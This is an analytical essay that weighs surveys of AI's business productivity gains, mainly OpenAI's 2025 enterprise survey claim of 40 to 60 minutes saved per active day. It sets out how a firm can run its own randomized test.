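
Readers can test PwC's explanation against its own numbers. Among the companies with both higher revenue and lower costs, 44% had applied AI to their products, services and experiences, compared with 17% of the others. But the others outnumber the successful companies by about seven to one, so most of the companies that applied AI in this way did not have both higher revenue and lower costs.

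| | Both benefits | Not both | Share with both benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied AI to products and services | 5% of all companies | 15% | 26% |
| Did not | 7% | 73% | 8% |

Companies that applied AI in this way were about three times as likely to report both benefits, but about three quarters of them still did not report both. AI may not have caused the threefold difference. PwC adjusted for sector, size and location, but a company whose sales were already rising may have had more money to put AI into its products and more reason to credit AI for the rise.

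### Agreement with the academic surveys

The academic surveys support the modest sceptical claim that the typical company had no visible financial gain from AI by the end of 2025. The median answer was no gain in both PwC's survey and the American survey of finance executives. But the chief executives PwC surveyed were much more positive than the executives in the four-country survey, only 11% of whom reported any effect on productivity over three years. PwC's survey, which produced one of the most quoted sceptical headlines of 2026, found financial benefits at four times that share of companies.

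Part of the difference comes from the questions the surveys asked. A company can cut costs by dropping an agency, or raise revenue by hiring more salespeople to follow up leads that AI found, without selling more per employee. The companies PwC surveyed were also larger. At least 28% had revenue of $1 billion or more, while half the firms in the finance survey had less than $46 million.

If Bain's percentages refer to whole companies, they are far higher than the academic results. The finance executives reported almost no effect of AI on employment or other operating costs in 2025, which is inconsistent with 43% of companies cutting their total costs by more than 10%. Bain's respondents were most likely describing savings in particular processes and counting older kinds of automation. In that case, the same companies could have reported "disappointing" savings below 10% to Bain and tiny gains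 in the academic surveys.

Gartner's 3% figure neither supports nor contradicts the academic surveys, because they did not measure whether companies had reached a target. Gartner also found that about a fifth of freed time goes into more innovative work. That fits the Korean evidence that saved time often fails to become output, though the other four fifths may include plenty of useful routine work.

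NANDA's 95% measures something different from the four-country survey, in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity. That survey was about sales per employee, while NANDA counted successful launches of one kind of software at a few dozen organisations. The finance survey contradicts the claim of zero return, since between a quarter and a half of its executives reported that AI had raised output per worker. Some of them were probably too optimistic, but nearly all of them would have to be wrong for NANDA's figure to be right.

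## Reading one vendor survey step by step

A vendor's survey needs the same scrutiny as a sceptical one. The survey in OpenAI's 2025 document is good practice because its main figure is well known and OpenAI published enough about it to allow some checking. It covered 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, said AI saved them an average of 40 to 60 minutes "per active day". Three quarters of the workers surveyed said AI had improved the speed or quality of their output.

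The 24-page document has no section on methods. OpenAI doesn't say how many people it invited, how it worded the questions, when it ran the survey or what it means by "active day".

No newer edition of the survey seems to exist. In August 2026 OpenAI published two studies based on usage records. *Enterprise signals* ranks customers by the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) per active user, and calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value". *How Organizations Use AI*, by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), does not measure productivity. A third study, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), counts requests. Between April and November 2026, active business users' weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold, but their requests to all models rose only 1.4-fold.

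The 40 to 60 minutes therefore appear to be OpenAI's latest figure for time saved, and they are a year old. By June 2026, the agent Codex generated 64% of the tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT, so customers now use AI quite differently.

A reader can examine any survey of this kind with seven questions:

1. Who paid for it?
2. Whom did it sample?
3. Who replied?
4. What did it ask?
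5. Compared with what?
6. Per what unit?
7. What follows for output?

If the publisher gives no answer, the reader has to make an assumption and should write it down, because the final figure will depend on it.

### Who paid, whom the survey sampled and who replied

OpenAI ran the survey and sells the product. It has a further interest in the finding that people who use more of the costlier features save more time, because its business customers can pay for extra use. This is a reason to check the finding, though it may be true.

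All the companies surveyed were paying OpenAI customers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had more than a million business customers at the time and did not explain how it chose these hundred. heise objects in *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* that OpenAI did not disclose the companies' size or origin, or whether it surveyed only users of its own products. OpenAI attributes the 75% to "surveyed workers" and the minutes to "ChatGPT Enterprise users", so the two figures may describe different groups.

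Even a random sample of customers would not represent companies in general. The American public companies that Chatterji and colleagues matched to a ChatGPT Enterprise account had median revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for other American public companies.

The response rate is unknown. The survey received 9,000 replies from almost 100 enterprises, an average of a little over 90 each. If these companies were as large as the median public company with an account, about 3% of their staff answered. The rate among those invited could be much higher, since OpenAI may have invited only a few hundred people at each company.

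OpenAI's current surveys suggest who might be missing from the 2025 survey. According to OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in Admin Console*, ChatGPT shows a survey invitation above the message box 120 days after a company sets up its account, and again after 240 days. Employees who have stopped opening ChatGPT by then will not see it. OpenAI also shows each customer an estimated participation rate, according to its *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, so it could presumably have published one for the 2025 survey if it collected the answers in the same way.

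MobileSyrup's *OpenAI claims AI saves workers up to an hour per day* (2025) reports that the survey's respondents had been using AI tools for only three to four weeks, which OpenAI's document doesn't mention. If so, the average time saved could be too low, because beginners are still learning, or too high, because some of them would soon lose interest.

### The wording and the comparison

OpenAI has published a questionnaire that customers can send to their own staff, and it is probably close to the one behind the 2025 figures. *Impact survey template* (2025) asks employees how many hours a week they estimate ChatGPT "helps you save on work-related tasks". The answer options are zero, less than 2, 2–5, 5–10 and more than 10 hours, the same bands that appear in the charts of the 2025 document. But the two questionnaires can't be identical, because the template has no question that could have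 produced, for example, the document's finding that 87% of IT workers reported faster resolution of IT problems.

The template improves on Microsoft's survey of early users by including the answer "Has increased my time", but the charts in the 2025 document leave that answer out. If OpenAI offered it but dropped the people who chose it, the average saving is too high. Suppose 90 of 100 workers save 2.5 hours a week and the other ten lose one hour. The average saving is 2.15 hours, but without the ten it is 2.5, or 16% more.

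The 75% is the share of workers who reported an improvement in speed, quality or both. OpenAI doesn't give the separate shares, and either could be much lower. The figure also doesn't measure how large the improvements were. The remaining 25%, or about 2,250 people at companies that pay for the product, reported neither benefit.

Each worker's estimate compares her work with her own guess at how it would have gone without AI, and earlier sections showed that such guesses are unreliable. The survey had no comparison group of workers without the tool. OpenAI's guide to its workspace analytics warns that the results of its current surveys "do not represent a causal ROI measurement". The 2025 document contains no such warning and presents its results as evidence of "measurable productivity and business impact".

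OpenAI also compared the workers by matching their answers to their usage records. Workers who used ChatGPT for about seven types of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four. Those who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's measure of use, as those who reported saving none. OpenAI concludes that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use".

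The records make these results stronger than a survey alone, because nobody had to remember how much they used ChatGPT. But the results don't show that a worker who moves from four types of task to seven will save five times as much time. An analyst who writes, codes and translates all day has more uses for ChatGPT than a receptionist, and would report a larger saving even if both used it as well as they could. People may also assume that a tool they open constantly must be saving them time. A company could test whether wider use saves time by training a randomly chosen half of its users in new kinds of task and then timing the work of both halves.

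### What an "active day" is

If the survey asked about hours per week, as the template does, OpenAI must have converted the answers into minutes per active day, and it doesn't explain how. An active day is probably one on which the person sent ChatGPT at least one message, since OpenAI's analytics guide defines weekly active users this way.

Converting weekly savings into savings per active day produces a larger daily figure for people who use the tool less often, even when they save the same amount each week. Suppose a worker chooses "2–5 hours" and OpenAI counts this as 3.5 hours. She saved 42 minutes per active day if she used ChatGPT on all five working days, but 105 minutes if she used it on two.

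The survey also reports its average as a range, which is odd. The range may reflect differences between groups of workers or different ways of turning the bands into numbers. Chance does not explain it, because there were 9,000 replies. If individual answers typically differ from the average by an hour, the margin of error is little more than a minute, or perhaps a few minutes if colleagues tend to give similar answers.

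OpenAI's announcement and the summary at the front of its document both omit the word "active" and give the saving as "40–60 minutes per day". Bloomberg Law then reported this range, whose midpoint is 50 minutes, as nearly an hour in the headline *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). For someone who uses ChatGPT three days a week, 50 minutes per active day averages 30 minutes per working day.

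### From fifty minutes to a firm's output

OpenAI's document has no measure of output for the companies surveyed. Of its six customer stories, the one about the bank BBVA comes closest to providing one. A chatbot there answers more than 9,000 legal queries a year from branches in Mexico, which let the bank move the equivalent of three full-time staff to other work. At roughly 2,000 working hours a year each, that is about 40 minutes per query, which is believable for a legal check, but three jobs are very few for a bank.

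To estimate what the survey's figure implies for a firm, a reader has to follow the saved time from the user's day to the firm's output, using the task-to-firm calculation described earlier:

- Fifty minutes is 10.4% of an eight-hour day.
- If users are active on three days in five, they save 6.3% of their week.
- If 40% of staff are users, the firm saves 2.5% of its hours.
- If half of that time becomes output, output rises by about 1.3%.

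Only the first step uses a number from OpenAI's survey. The other inputs are assumptions, and the table adds a low and a high case.

| Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per active day | Sourced: OpenAI's range and its midpoint | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Active days in a five-day week | Illustrative | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of staff who are users | Illustrative, except the high case (US Census Bureau) | 20% | 40% | 55% |
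| Share of saved time that becomes output | Illustrative; the middle case is Forrester's assumption | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Result: share of the firm's hours saved** | Calculated | 0.7% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| **Result: gain in output** | Calculated: hours saved × share that becomes output | 0.2% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

The 55% is the share of American workers who use AI on the job, according to Census Bureau data from August 2026 reported in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. It includes people who use free tools or use AI rarely, so it overstates the share who regularly use any one product. A company that licensed everybody could still exceed it.

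Changing a single assumption noticeably moves the middle result of 1.3%. If "active day" meant any working day, the gain would be 2.1%. If workers reported twice the time they saved, it would be 0.6%. If a third of the saved time became output, which is about the most that the Korean survey's estimate allows at face value, the gain would be 0.8%.

Even if every employee used ChatGPT every day, saved a full hour and spent all of it on equally productive work, output would rise by 14%, because seven hours would produce what eight did before. The time-saving figure therefore can't justify a claim that a company will double its output.

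The calculation may still understate AI's benefit to some firms. Three quarters of the users in OpenAI's survey said they could now do tasks they previously couldn't, such as writing a program or automating a spreadsheet. An estimate of time saved doesn't easily capture these new tasks. The survey also predates most of the growth in agents, which can work while their user does something else. A firm that uses agents heavily therefore has reason to measure its own gains instead of relying on the high case.

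### How the headline and a small gain can both be true

In the middle case, a company with 1,000 staff and $200 million in annual revenue has 400 users, who each save 50 minutes on three days a week. That is 1,000 hours a week, or 2.5% of the 40,000 hours all staff work. Staff put 500 of the saved hours to productive use. If sales rise in proportion, annual revenue grows by about $2.5 million.

Ordinary changes in revenue would hide a gain of that size, so an executive at this company could reasonably answer "no impact" in the four-country survey. A user who told OpenAI that ChatGPT saved her 50 minutes on the days she used it would also be right.

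The purchase could still be worthwhile. According to heise, ChatGPT Business, a smaller version of the product, costs $29 per user a month, so 400 licences would cost about $139,000 a year. At Forrester's $38 an hour, the 500 productive hours a week are worth nearly $1 million a year. Training and checking would reduce the difference, and the company gains nothing if no one buys the extra work.

OpenAI's survey therefore shows only that many respondents, who use ChatGPT at companies that pay for it, believe it saves them about a tenth of each day they use it. It doesn't show that they are right, that their colleagues save as much, or that their employers produce more. The large savings reported by the heaviest users are probably the least likely to apply to other workers, since those users' jobs may suit ChatGPT unusually well.

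### A test of the buyer's own

A company that wants a figure for itself can get a better one than OpenAI's, provided it plans the test before the rollout. OpenAI's *Measuring impact and ROI* (2025) sensibly advises customers to choose measures tied to their company's goals and to record a baseline before or during the rollout. Before is better, because a baseline recorded during the rollout may already include the effect of the tool. OpenAI then suggests surveying users after 60 to 90 days and collecting stories of tasks that went from days to hours. It doesn't mention a comparison group, and success stories will leave out the tasks that got slower.

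The company should first choose one main outcome and write it down. An insurer's claims department might use claims settled per paid hour, excluding any claim reopened within 60 days. If the company waits until the results are in, a manager who checks ten unrelated measures has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" change at the usual 5% threshold, even if the tool does nothing.

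Next, the company should choose at random which teams get the tool first, as the electronics manufacturer in the GitHub Copilot trials did, but leave a longer gap before the other teams start. Half the teams might start in January and the rest in July. Randomly selecting whole teams is usually better than selecting individuals, because colleagues share tips and pass work to one another. The company should compare the two halves until July, counting everyone in the early teams whether or not they use the tool.

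The number of teams limits how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose the change in a team's output from its own past level varies with a standard deviation of 10% for reasons unrelated to AI. With *k* teams in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is roughly 1.96 × 10% × √(2/*k*).

| Teams in each group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±8.8 points |
| 20 | ±6.2 points |
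| 50 | ±3.9 points |
| 450 | ±1.3 points |

Few companies could detect the middle case's 1.3% gain, because they would need about 450 teams in each group just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the gain. A small test also can't show whether a cheap licence pays for itself, since a gain of about 0.4% of a user's time covers the price. But 20 teams in each group are enough to cast serious doubt on a promised gain of 20% and to reveal a large loss. Companies can narrow the margin by testing the tool on one kind of work that it should speed up a lot, or by using a longer record of each team's past output.

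The counts should cover both finished work and errors. For claims handling, that means settled cases, reopened cases, complaints and the hours reviewers spend checking. Errors can take months to appear, so the counts should continue after the second group gets the tool, with each piece of work counted under the group that produced it. Someone who doesn't know which teams had the tool should also grade a sample of the finished work, because the counts miss a decline in quality that no customer complains about.

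Questions to staff are still useful for finding out where the tool helps. The survey that OpenAI suggests sending before the rollout asks people how much time they expect ChatGPT to save them, in the same bands as the later one. The answers measure hope, and someone who predicted 2–5 hours may simply choose the same band again. It would be better to put questions like these to both groups, on randomly chosen days and without recording names:

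- How long did the last claim you finished take, including checking and corrections?
- How much of that time did you spend correcting work by a colleague or an AI tool?
- Was the claim easier, harder or about the same as usual?

Respondents don't have to imagine working without AI to answer these questions, because the other group provides the comparison. Users can also say whether the tool sped up a particular claim, slowed it down or did neither, as long as the company treats the answer as an opinion.

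Managers should answer different questions, such as what work their team finished last month that it would otherwise have left undone, and who needed that work. If the early teams report shorter tasks but do not settle more claims, managers can check whether the saved time is being lost to approval queues or longer meetings, or whether there are too few claims to settle.
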